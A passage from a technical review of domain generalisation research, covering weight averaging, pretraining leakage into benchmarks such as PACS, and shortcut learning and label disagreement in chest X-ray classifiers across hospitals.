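In their second comparison, Gupta and Sethi tested whether separate numbers for each source domain are any better than one shared number. The difference averaged −0.13 points, with a 90% interval from −0.43 to 0.17. Because the whole interval lies within one point of zero, they claim that the two versions are practically equivalent on average over these four datasets. They do not extend the claim to any single dataset. When they scored the last checkpoint instead of the selected one, the interval widened to between −1.13 and 0.50, so they could no longer claim equivalence.

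An interval that fits inside a one-point margin is stronger evidence for a tie than a difference that fails to reach significance. The interval for CORAL's lead over ERM on PACS, from −1.6 to +2.2 points, extends beyond that margin, so DomainBed's three repetitions could not show that the two differ or that they are equivalent.

The study also included a control that used the method's software but learned no scaling and had no extra penalties. Over the four datasets, it averaged about 1.7 points below ERM, the same as the full method's deficit to within a tenth of a point. The deficit therefore seems to come mostly from how the software updates the network, which differs from ERM's updates in its handling of batch normalisation and its limit on gradient size. Gupta and Sethi also found that a programming error had kept one of the method's penalties at zero in every run. They limit their conclusion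 to this implementation and say it does not count against methods that really use curved geometry.

### Averaging to reduce the swings

In Gupta and Sethi's experiments, the choice of checkpoint changed scores by about as much as many of the differences they measured. Selecting the checkpoint on source data beat taking the last one in 20 of 24 combinations of version and dataset, and the average gain over all 24 was 0.97 points.

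Arpit and colleagues, who proposed Ensemble of Averages, found that accuracy on the target domain jumps up and down within a single training run, even while accuracy on the source domains is stable. Stopping a few hundred steps earlier or later can therefore change the score noticeably.

The proposed remedy is a moving average of the weights that begins near the start of training. Each training step moves the weights partly in a useful direction and partly at random, depending on which images are in the batch, and averaging over many steps cancels much of the random part. The averaged network's target accuracy is higher and changes more smoothly during training. Its accuracy on the source domains also ranks checkpoints more nearly in order of target accuracy, so source validation is a better guide to when to stop.

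Averaging within a run cannot remove the differences between runs, so Ensemble of Averages combines several runs. If each network's prediction has variance v and any two have correlation ρ, the average of E predictions has variance v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/E). Adding runs shrinks only the (1 − ρ)/E term. With ResNet-50, the ensemble averaged 68.0% over five DomainBed datasets, about four points above ordinary ERM, but every network in the ensemble has to process each test image.

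Steadier scores also reduce the number of repetitions needed to compare methods, because that number grows with the square of the spread. If averaging halved the run-to-run spread of both ERM and the new method on PACS, detecting a half-point difference would take 12 repetitions per method instead of 48.

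## Pretrained models: when the test domain is no longer unseen

A network's starting weights can affect its PACS score far more than the choice of method or chance variation between runs. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on PACS from random weights and averaged 36.3% on the held-out styles. The same training method reached 94.3% when it started from CLIP, which is pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images and their captions. The CLIP network also has a different architecture, but a ResNet-50 that starts from ImageNet weights scores about 85%, so pretraining must account for most of the gap.

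Leave-one-domain-out evaluation excludes the target style from the benchmark's training data, but not from the data used to pretrain the network. ImageNet pretraining helps a network with photos, and CLIP's pretraining also covers paintings, cartoons and sketches. The PACS paintings and cartoons came from Google Images, and web-scale training sets also come from the web. Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M, the 400 million captioned images used to train their version of CLIP, for the nearest neighbours of benchmark images and found some exact duplicates.

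CLIP can classify PACS images without any training on PACS. It has an encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text, and pretraining pushes the vectors of an image and its caption towards the same direction. To classify a sketch, one compares its vector with those of "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a guitar" and so on, and picks the closest. This method, called zero-shot classification, scored 97.0% on PACS in experiments by Teterwak and colleagues. When they fine-tuned the same model on the source styles with ERM, accuracy on the held-out style fell to 85.2%.

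### Frozen features and the distance from ImageNet

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, looked for signs that accuracy on the target domain comes from the pretrained weights instead of the source domains. They trained a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights by linear probing, which freezes the network and trains only a new final layer, and by fine-tuning, which updates the whole network and so makes more use of the source data.

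| Held-out style | Distance from ImageNet | Final layer only (%) | Whole network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 103.8 | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| Art painting | 128.1 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| Cartoon | 148.5 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| Sketch | 209.7 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

The Fréchet Inception Distance measures how far a style is from ImageNet by comparing the statistics of a network's features on the two sets of images. The further a style is from ImageNet, the more the pretrained network gains from fine-tuning on the other styles. The gain is 31 points on sketches and zero on photos. A score of 97% on photos is therefore almost no evidence that a network learned anything transferable from paintings, cartoons and sketches.

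On Office-Home, whose domains are mostly closer to ImageNet, linear probing was more accurate than fine-tuning (67.9% against 65.5%). For four target domains from Office-Home, VLCS and DomainNet, accuracy rose as Yu and colleagues froze more of the network. They cite one explanation from earlier theoretical work, that fine-tuning can distort features that were already good. Under this explanation too, the features that worked on the target came from pretraining.

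Methods also differ little when pretraining already covers the target domain. The method that Behnam and Wang tested beat ERM on frozen features, but not when they fine-tuned the whole network with photos held out. It then scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM.

### Pretraining without labels

ImageNet weights carry information about both images and class labels. Yu and colleagues removed the label information by switching to self-supervised weights, which come from training on images alone. MoCo, for example, trains a network to match two altered copies of the same image. With self-supervised weights, fine-tuning beat linear probing on every Office-Home domain. With the MoCo-v2 weights for ResNet-50, fine-tuning averaged 57.3% and linear probing 43.4%. Changing the architecture but keeping the labelled pretraining did not have this effect.

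Yu and colleagues therefore recommend two changes to the usual protocol:

1. Start from self-supervised or random weights when comparing algorithms.
2. Test each trained model on several target domains, because it is harder to tune a model to several targets at once by looking at their labels. In one experiment, such tuning raised accuracy by 1.26 points with one target domain and by 0.72 with three.

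They reran ten algorithms this way. ERM fell from 66.5% to 57.3% on Office-Home but only from 85.5% to 84.1% on PACS. The ImageNet labels probably help more with Office-Home's 65 kinds of everyday object than with the seven broad classes of PACS.

Some rankings changed a lot. RSC rose from seventh to second, and Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across domains, fell from third to eighth with ResNet-50. But small differences in accuracy can produce such changes. In a second comparison, which used a self-supervised vision transformer, the algorithms ranked second to seventh were within 0.4 points of one another.

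Yu and colleagues argue that self-supervised weights can stand in for training from scratch. The ranking of algorithms trained from scratch had a correlation of 0.58 with the ranking for self-supervised ResNet-50 and 0.60 with that for the transformer, compared with 0.26 for labelled ImageNet weights. But with only ten algorithms, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so this is weak evidence. The result for SWAD is firmer, since it had the highest average with all three kinds of pretrained weights. When trained from scratch, it beat ERM by 4.2 points on DomainNet and 6.2 on NICO++, a set of photos of 60 kinds of object in six settings.

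Self-supervised weights reduce the leak but don't remove it, because the network has still seen over a million photos. Training from scratch would remove it, but only DomainNet and NICO++ are large enough, and it takes a lot of compute. On NICO++, ERM's accuracy was 49.1% from scratch and 77.5% with ImageNet weights. On DomainNet, it was 42.9% from scratch and 59.0% with ImageNet weights on real photos, but 12.8% and 12.6% on quick line doodles. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, including the length of training, but these differences are unlikely to explain why pretraining on photos raised accuracy on photos and not on doodles.

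### How well CLIP already knew each image

Teterwak and colleagues first tested whether a model does well on individual images that closely resemble something in its pretraining data. This similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. On PACS, accuracy was 97.2% on the more similar images and 95.6% on the rest.

A different measure worked much better. The alignment score of an image x with the correct class text t is

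cos(f_I(x), f_T(t)) = ⟨f_I(x), f_T(t)⟩ / (‖f_I(x)‖ ‖f_T(t)‖),

where f_I and f_T are CLIP's image and text encoders before any fine-tuning, and t is a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". After fine-tuning on the source domains, accuracy was close to zero on images with the lowest scores and close to perfect on those with the highest.

They used the score to divide the test images of five DomainBed datasets:

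- Below 0.15, they discarded the images, because many had wrong labels.
- From 0.15 to 0.21, they called the images "out-of-pretraining".
- From 0.21 to 0.4, they called them "in-pretraining".
- Above 0.4, they discarded the images, because many contained the written name of the class, which CLIP can read.

"Out-of-pretraining" is a misleading name, because a low score means only that CLIP did not connect the image with its label. Similar images may well have been in the pretraining data. Teterwak and colleagues also put the boundary at 0.21 because accuracy began to rise there, so some of the difference in accuracy between the two groups comes from how they chose the boundary.

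In PACS, 8,621 images were in-pretraining and 1,065 were out-of-pretraining. All the models below started from the same CLIP weights. CLIPood and MIRO keep the fine-tuned network close to the pretrained one. CLIPood does this by averaging the two networks' weights, and MIRO by preserving the pretrained features.

| Model | All of PACS (%) | In-pretraining (%) | Out-of-pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
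| CLIP, zero-shot | 97.0 | 98.5 | 81.4 |
| ERM | 85.2 | 87.1 | 76.9 |
| SWAD | 92.4 | 94.6 | 79.1 |
| CLIPood | 96.8 | 97.7 | 87.2 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 97.2 | 98.1 | 87.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the target style too | 97.2 | 97.8 | 92.9 |

On in-pretraining images, the best methods match a network also trained on labelled images in the target style, but none of them beats zero-shot CLIP. On the other images, they score about six points above zero-shot CLIP and about five points below that network. Training on the source styles therefore helps mostly on images that CLIP handled badly.

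On out-of-pretraining images, CLIPood corrected 62 of zero-shot CLIP's 160 errors and introduced 15 new ones. On in-pretraining images, it corrected 70 errors but introduced 179. Overall, it classified 62 fewer images correctly than zero-shot CLIP, the model it started from.

Pretraining accounts for at most part of MIRO's drop from 98.1% to 87.8%, because even the network trained on the target falls from 97.8% to 92.9%. Out-of-pretraining images are harder in themselves, partly because the labelled object is often small. The scores on them may also be too high, because the lower cut-off removed many valid images that were especially hard for CLIP. It removed about 305 images from PACS, and most of the PACS labels below it were correct in the samples that Teterwak and colleagues checked by hand.

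Over the five datasets, CLIPood averaged 84.7% on in-pretraining images and 57.1% on the rest, compared with 91.0% and 75.8% for the network trained on the target. Much of the shortfall comes from Terra Incognita, a dataset of photos from automatic wildlife cameras. Without it, CLIPood is less than half a point behind on in-pretraining images and 7.6 points behind on the rest.

### A harder test for CLIP

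Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, checked whether the domains of standard benchmarks are far apart for CLIP by estimating how unfamiliar each domain would be to a model familiar with another. Domains from the same benchmark clustered together. Since zero-shot CLIP also does well on these benchmarks, they concluded that the usual tests are too easy for large pretrained models.

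Their first alternative is to fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet and test it on 33 datasets, including each PACS style as a separate dataset, satellite images, aircraft models and microscope slides of tissue. They gave each dataset an unfamiliarity score, which is the average of an image score and a text score. The image score measures how far the dataset's pictures are from ImageNet's. The text score is the probability that CLIP assigns to the dataset's own class names when it classifies the pictures using those names and ImageNet's together.

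Fine-tuning helped less on more unfamiliar datasets, with a correlation of −0.76. The correlation was only −0.10 for the image part alone, against −0.61 for the text part. This test therefore seems to be hard largely because of new classes, whereas PACS keeps the classes fixed and changes only the style. A model could do badly on the 33 datasets and still handle a new drawing style well.

The second alternative is to make CLIP forget certain domains, because retraining it without them would cost too much. Son and colleagues used gradient reversal, as in DANN, to make CLIP's features for DomainNet images indistinguishable from its features for random noise. At the same time, they trained it on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its general abilities.

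Zero-shot accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches and from 12.1% to 0.3% on its doodles. The forgetting was incomplete, and it also affected ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 54.2% to 48.8%.

Son and colleagues then fine-tuned the altered model on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. It scored 33.2% after fine-tuning with MIRO and 45.8% with CLIPood, down from 52.7% before fine-tuning. Both methods rely on staying close to the pretrained weights, which helps less when those weights hold less relevant knowledge. But they saw similar drops on unfamiliar datasets before the forgetting, so the forgetting cannot be the only cause.

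Their own method, which learns to represent style separately from class, scored 62.2%. They chose its settings by average accuracy over the 33 target datasets, which is a form of oracle selection. But the averages for the settings they tried differed by only about three points, so tuning probably explains little of the lead.

### Scores near the ceiling

*Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLMs for Domain Generalization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists recent scores on PACS and Terra Incognita. Some come from multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

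| Model | PACS (%) | Terra Incognita (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 96.2 | 33.4 |
| InternVL3-8B, without fine-tuning | 96.3 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 97.8 | 60.5 |
| InternVL3-8B, fine-tuned by Xu and colleagues | 98.1 | 70.7 |
| SIMPLE+ | 99.0 | 59.0 |

Xu and colleagues trained InternVL3-8B, an open multimodal model, on the source domains both to name the object directly and to write out reasoning before naming it. SIMPLE+ (2023) matches images with suitable pretrained models.

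*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) reports that a larger version of CLIP, combining several text prompts and several views of each image, reaches 98.5% on PACS without any target labels. The model misclassifies 1 of the 1,670 photos, 9 cartoons, 17 paintings and 183 of the 3,929 sketches, so sketches account for 87% of the errors.

Such scores are good evidence that a model can recognise these seven classes in these four styles, but much weaker evidence of how it would do on other tasks. GPT-4o is 1.6 points ahead of CLIP on PACS but 27 points ahead on Terra Incognita. SIMPLE+ leads on PACS but is almost 12 points behind the fine-tuned InternVL3-8B on Terra Incognita.

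PACS can also no longer separate good methods from slightly better ones. The method in *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026), which learns how to describe styles in CLIP's text prompts, beats an earlier prompt method on PACS by 0.5 points with a ResNet-50 and by 0.1 with a vision transformer. A gain of 0.1 points in the four-style mean means about 16 more correctly classified sketches if accuracy on the other styles stays the same.

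A near-perfect score also does not imply that the model learned anything from the source styles. *SHED* (2026) reports that CoOp, which learns the wording of CLIP's prompts from the source images, scores below zero-shot CLIP on PACS. On Terra Incognita, however, CoOp raises accuracy from 33.4% to 47.0%, because CLIP does poorly on that task without training on the source domains.

### Deployed systems are pretrained too

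One reply is that the leak reflects normal practice. Almost anyone who builds an image classifier now starts from a pretrained model, so a benchmark that forbids pretraining tests a situation that rarely occurs. Yu and colleagues partly agree. They advise people who only want the highest accuracy to use the strongest pretrained weights available, and they reserve their stricter protocol for measuring how well a method generalises from its training data.

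The reply holds for the claim that a particular system can classify sketches. If CLIP learned to recognize sketches from web images, it will still recognize them when a company uses it to sort sketches. It doesn't hold for the claim that a training method helps networks cope with unseen styles, because CLIP was trained on images in all four PACS styles.

For ordinary images, pretraining may even make PACS accuracy a better predictor of accuracy on a fifth style. Mosaics and children's crayon drawings are on the web too, often with captions, so a model that scores 98% on PACS will probably recognise a dog in either. It would do so because the web covers these styles, so the result would be weak evidence of what the model learned from the source styles.

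Collecting new test images after a model's training date would not make their domain unseen. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested pretrained time-series forecasting models only on data from after their training. The models' advantage still depended on which domains they had trained on, and it was largest in the domain that supplied most of one model's pretraining data. New photos of dogs would likewise rule out exact duplicates, but CLIP would still have trained on other photos of dogs. The paper recommends holding out whole domains, which is possible only if developers disclose what their models trained on.

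The reply is weakest when the model is used on images unlike those on the web. Terra Incognita shows that pretraining on photos of the same subjects is not enough. The web has plenty of photos of coyotes and raccoons, but far fewer taken by a fixed camera at night with the animal half out of the frame. In experiments by Teterwak and colleagues, the best method scored 58.5% on this dataset, while a network trained on labelled images from the target cameras scored 92.4%. On PACS, the best method matched the network trained on the target domain.

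Pretraining may not help with a local shortcut either. A model could learn from web captions what a chest X-ray looks like, and perhaps what pneumonia looks like, but it would not learn to ignore signs of which hospital an image came from. If those signs help predict the label in the source data, fine-tuning can teach even a well-pretrained network to use them.

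## Chest X-rays from several hospitals

Chest X-rays are the closest of the three benchmarks to a practical use of domain generalisation, because a hospital that buys a diagnostic network usually has not supplied the images used to train it. The X-ray labels are less certain than those of the digits or PACS, because radiologists often disagree about whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and most public collections take their labels from radiologists' written reports.

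### Five public collections

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, published 108,948 frontal X-rays of 32,717 patients from the NIH Clinical Center in Bethesda, Maryland. Their software searched the accompanying reports for the names of eight diseases and used grammatical rules to discard negated or uncertain mentions. When they checked it against people's annotations of reports from Indiana University, it found 93% of the pneumonia reports, but about a third of the reports it marked as pneumonia were marked wrongly. These figures are rough because only 40 of the Indiana reports had pneumonia. Later experiments mostly use an enlarged version with 112,120 images.

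Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, published 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital. Their software also applies fixed rules to the reports, but it has a separate label for uncertain mentions. They compared it with the NIH software on 1,000 Stanford reports labelled by two radiologists, using the F1 score, which combines the share of positive labels that are right with the share of true cases found (1 is perfect). On uncertain mentions of pneumonia, the Stanford software scored 0.82 and the NIH software 0.25. Irvin and colleagues developed their rules on Stanford's reports, so only the NIH software was tested on a held-out hospital.

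MIMIC-CXR comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It has two sets of labels, one from the Stanford software and one from the NIH's (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020, *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*).

Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) published *PadChest*, a dataset of 160,868 X-rays from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. Physicians labelled 27% of the accompanying Spanish reports by hand, and a neural network trained on those labels labelled the rest. Bustos and colleagues classify pneumonia as a diagnosis rather than a finding visible in the image, because doctors also rely on symptoms, laboratory tests and physical examination to diagnose it. They doubt that a network could match doctors on such diagnoses from the X-ray alone.

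The fifth collection comes from a pneumonia detection challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which reused NIH images with new labels. A single radiologist marked each image for lung opacity, a whitish area that can be caused by pneumonia or something else. Testing an NIH-trained network on the RSNA collection therefore changes the labels but not the hospital.

The pneumonia rates below are for frontal X-rays only and come from *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021).

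| Collection | Hospital | Source of the labels | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | Software applied to reports | 1.28% |
| CheXpert | Stanford, California | Software applied to reports | 2.45% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston, Massachusetts | Software applied to reports | 7.37% |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | Physicians (27% of reports), then a neural network | 4.90% |
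| RSNA | Bethesda (NIH images) | One radiologist per image | Not comparable, because the label is lung opacity |

These rates depend partly on the labelling rules. In CheXpert's training data, the software marked pneumonia as present in 2.4% of studies and as uncertain in 8.3%. Counting the uncertain studies as positive would raise the pneumonia rate to 10.8%.

### Mount Sinai, the NIH and Indiana

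The pneumonia study that compared these three hospital systems also exists as a preprint by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. It used 158,323 frontal X-rays, of which 112,120 came from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. Zech and colleagues fine-tuned a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, from ImageNet weights. They trained it on the NIH's images, on Mount Sinai's and on both, and kept back 20% of the patients at each of the two hospitals for testing. These are the AUCs for pneumonia:

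| Training hospitals | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In all five natural comparisons, the score was lower on patients from other hospitals than on new patients from the training hospitals. The difference was statistically significant in three of them, when the NIH network was tested at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network at the NIH, and the joint network at Indiana.

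The other two comparisons, at Indiana, are weak evidence that the single-hospital networks generalised. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% intervals for its AUCs are about 0.16 wide. Both intervals are compatible with a fall in AUC of more than 0.1.

The largest drop is the hardest to interpret, because the joint network scored high only on the mixture of patients from its two training hospitals. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so its 0.815 at Indiana was no worse than its score at either training hospital.

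AUC is the share of pairs, each with one X-ray showing pneumonia and one without, in which the network scores the pneumonia X-ray higher. If the test patients had pneumonia at the same rates as the full collections, about 73% of these pairs would match a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who does not. Recognising the hospital is enough to rank all of those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gives an AUC of 0.861 on the mixture. If the joint network ranked all of those cross-hospital pairs correctly and performed within each hospital as the table shows, its AUC on the mixture would be between 0.93 and 0.95, depending on how it ranked the few remaining pairs. The fall to 0.815 therefore comes mostly from losing an advantage that existed only because the test mixed two hospitals.

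A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right were especially informative, but the network could identify the hospital without them.

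The same problem occurred inside Mount Sinai. A network perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and 41.1% of the ward patients had pneumonia versus 32.8% of the emergency patients. Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Training and testing at one hospital therefore does not rule out such shortcuts.

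AUC also doesn't show what a drop would mean for patients. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test set so that the network caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening tool might. The joint network then correctly cleared 70.6% of patients without pneumonia in the mixture but only 23.0% at Indiana.

### Changing the pneumonia rate on purpose

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the reliance on hospital, Zech and colleagues built five artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. They trained one network on each group and tested it on new patients with the same split, and then on Indiana. The column for hospital alone gives the AUC, calculated from the rates, of a ranking that uses only the patient's hospital.

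| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | Hospital alone | New patients from both hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the network did about as well at Indiana as on new patients from those hospitals. When the rates differed, its score on new patients from the training hospitals rose by between 0.07 and 0.16, and its score at Indiana fell. The rise is far too large to be chance, and it occurred whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so it cannot be due to something peculiar to Mount Sinai's patients. The size of the fall at Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals there are wide and overlap.

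The experiment gives strong evidence that unequal rates inflate the score on source hospitals. It also shows how source validation can go wrong, as on coloured MNIST. Anyone choosing among these five networks by AUC on their own held-back patients would pick the one with the lowest score at Indiana.

### What else changes at a new hospital

On rotated MNIST the angle is the only thing that changes. Between hospitals, several things change at once, and one AUC cannot separate them.

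Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average and mostly inpatients, many too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas Indiana's were all outpatients with an average age of about 50. Pneumonia may be more advanced in one group than in the other, and so easier to see.

The images are also taken differently. In most standard X-rays the beam passes from back to front, but portable X-rays of patients in bed usually go from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. Bustos and colleagues warn that a network trained on few front-to-back images may therefore wrongly predict cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Fluid around the lungs also has a different shape when the patient is lying down. These changes are separate from differences in scanners or image-processing software.

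A different disease rate alone would not change AUC if the X-rays of sick patients and of healthy patients each kept the same distribution. The disease rate matters when the network learns shortcuts, and it also changes the share of alarms that are correct. The NIH network's alarms were correct 40% of the time at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at Indiana, although its AUC was slightly higher at Indiana.

The labelling rules also differ. Zech and colleagues marked a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a more liberal rule than at the other two hospitals. They give this as one explanation for Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate.

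Such a rule can have a large effect on AUC. Suppose a network gives every definite case of pneumonia in CheXpert a high score and all other X-rays the same lower score. If uncertain cases count as negative, its AUC is 1. If they count as positive, definite cases make up only 23% of the positives, and the AUC is 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.5 ≈ 0.61. A real network would probably give uncertain cases intermediate scores and lose less, but part of a drop in AUC at a new hospital can still come from the labels alone.

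### Disagreement about the labels

Cohen and colleagues argue that this last cause deserves more attention than changes in the images. They say most work on medical images assumes that p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, is the same everywhere, and that only the mix of images or the disease rates vary. If hospitals label the same image differently, p(y|x) changes, which is called concept shift. A network trained at one hospital may then be unable to match another hospital's labels, however well it reads X-rays.

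The most direct evidence comes from NIH images that other groups relabelled. The new labels generally agreed poorly with the original ones on positive cases, with an F1 score as low as 10% for pneumonia. This is partly because Cohen and colleagues treated RSNA's label for lung opacity, a broader category, as a pneumonia label too. But even two sets of opacity labels, both made by people looking at the images, matched with an F1 score of only 73%. The second set came from a Google study with three readers per image, and those readers disagreed about opacity in 10% of cases.

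Programs that extract labels from reports agree with each other much more closely. When Cohen and colleagues counted only definite positives and negatives, the two programs that labelled MIMIC-CXR disagreed most about fractures, on 0.6% of cases. They infer that most of the disagreement comes from the radiologists. But both programs work from the same reports, so their agreement doesn't show whether the reports are right.

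Cohen and colleagues then trained networks separately on the NIH, PadChest, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR images and tested each on the other three datasets. Performance carried over best for cardiomegaly, oedema (fluid in the lungs) and effusion (fluid around them). It carried over worst for "infiltration", a vague term for something abnormal in the lung, where the ranking of images was inverted between the NIH and PadChest. For pneumonia, the NIH network did poorly on the other datasets and the other networks did poorly on the NIH images, although they did well on one another's.

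They also measured how often networks trained on different collections gave the same answer, using Cohen's kappa (named after a different Cohen):

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance. Networks trained on the same data with different seeds had kappas between 75% and 86%, which sets a rough ceiling. Agreement between networks from different collections was often much lower, even when both had a good AUC. This is possible because two networks can reach the same AUC while missing different patients. The reverse also happened for some conditions, with networks that agreed with each other but had a poor AUC.

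Before comparing the networks, Cohen and colleagues recalibrated each one on the test collection so that a score of 0.5 marked its best threshold. Badly placed thresholds therefore cannot explain the disagreement. The paper's main argument for concept shift is that a change in the images alone should not leave more than half of the conditions predictable across hospitals while the rest vary so much. This is suggestive but not decisive, because a new scanner may hurt predictions more for fainter conditions. The relabelling is better evidence because the images stay fixed.

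Zhang and colleagues point out that a hospital could train a network on its own data, which beat transferring a network from elsewhere in almost all their experiments. Cohen and colleagues warn that this may only teach the network local labelling habits. Both can be right, because a network that copies those habits will score better on a test that uses the hospital's own labels. Finding out whether the network diagnoses better or just copies those habits would require labels from a source outside the hospital's routine reports, such as a panel of radiologists or the patients' later outcomes.

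### PadChest as the fixed target

Zhang and colleagues adapted DomainBed to hospital data and compared ERM with seven specialised methods. They trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and always tested on PadChest, because it was the only collection from outside the United States and earlier work had found it the hardest target. They selected models either by source validation or by validation on NIH images, which they used for nothing else.

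For each method they tried ten random hyperparameter settings and repeated the whole search five times. One task was to predict eight labels together, and the other was to predict pneumonia only. The methods not yet described are RVP, which penalises the standard deviation of the loss between source domains, and IGA, which aligns the gradients that different domains produce. These are the mean AUCs on PadChest:

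| Method | Eight labels, source validation | Eight labels, selected on NIH | Pneumonia, source validation | Pneumonia, selected on NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.862 | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.697 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.860 | 0.725 | 0.730 |
| IRM | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| VREx | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.719 | 0.712 |
| RVP | 0.847 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.725 |
| IGA | 0.794 | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.643 |
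| CORAL | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.756 | 0.735 |
| MLDG | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.600 | 0.578 |
| ERM trained on PadChest | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.841 | 0.841 |

No method beat ERM consistently, and IGA and MLDG were clearly worse. The largest gain was CORAL's on pneumonia, at 0.038 with source validation. Over the five repetitions, the standard deviation was 0.053 for ERM and 0.007 for CORAL, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.024. The gain is about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence. CORAL's much smaller spread could still matter to someone who can run only one search.

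The gap between ERM and a network trained on PadChest was 0.032 for the eight labels together and 0.123 for pneumonia alone. Disagreement about labels would produce this pattern, because diagnosing pneumonia depends on more than the image. Other explanations are possible, such as the rarity of pneumonia in CheXpert.

For ERM, choosing models on the NIH images gave lower scores on both tasks, even though the NIH supplied no training data and so might seem a better stand-in for a new hospital. The differences are within the noise, but the NIH's pneumonia labels match those of other collections so poorly that they may be a bad guide to performance in Spain.

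All five repetitions test at PadChest, which an earlier comparison picked because ordinary networks did worst there. This leaves specialised methods the most room for improvement, so their failure to beat ERM is stronger evidence against them than a tie at an easy hospital would be. But the fall in AUC probably overstates what ERM would lose at a typical hospital, and the results are not averaged over other hospitals to correct for this. Testing at one hospital also leaves open whether CORAL's lead on pneumonia would hold in Boston or Stanford.

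Zhang and colleagues found with a second dataset that a site can look unusual without being hard to predict. They predicted deaths in American intensive care units and held out the South, whose patients seemed the most distinct. ERM trained on other regions scored 0.879, compared with 0.852 for a network trained on the South itself. Because there was no drop for a specialised method to fix, they drew no conclusions from that comparison about which method is best.

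### When a second hospital makes a network worse

The table omits Zhang and colleagues' result for a network trained on all four collections, including PadChest. That network scored 0.812 on PadChest's pneumonia cases, while the network trained on PadChest alone scored 0.841, so adding data from other hospitals seems to have lowered the score.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this effect systematically in *When More is Less*. They trained one DenseNet-121 on a single hospital's dataset (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH or PadChest) and another on that dataset plus a second hospital's. They did this for every ordered pair of hospitals and each of nine labels, which gives 108 cases, and ran each case with three seeds. They tested both networks on new patients from both hospitals. This is an easier test than a held-out domain, and the extra data should have helped because it came from one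 of the test hospitals.

Compton and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups of test patients, the sick and the healthy at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's images to the training set lowered it in 47 of the 108 cases, or 43%. When they shrank the combined training set to the size of the original one, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of cases, so some of the benefit in the other cases came from having more images.

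They attribute the losses to the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found. If hospital A has more pneumonia than hospital B, the shortcut raises accuracy on sick patients at A and healthy patients at B, and lowers it on healthy patients at A and sick patients at B. Accuracy changed in this way in 37 of the 47 cases.

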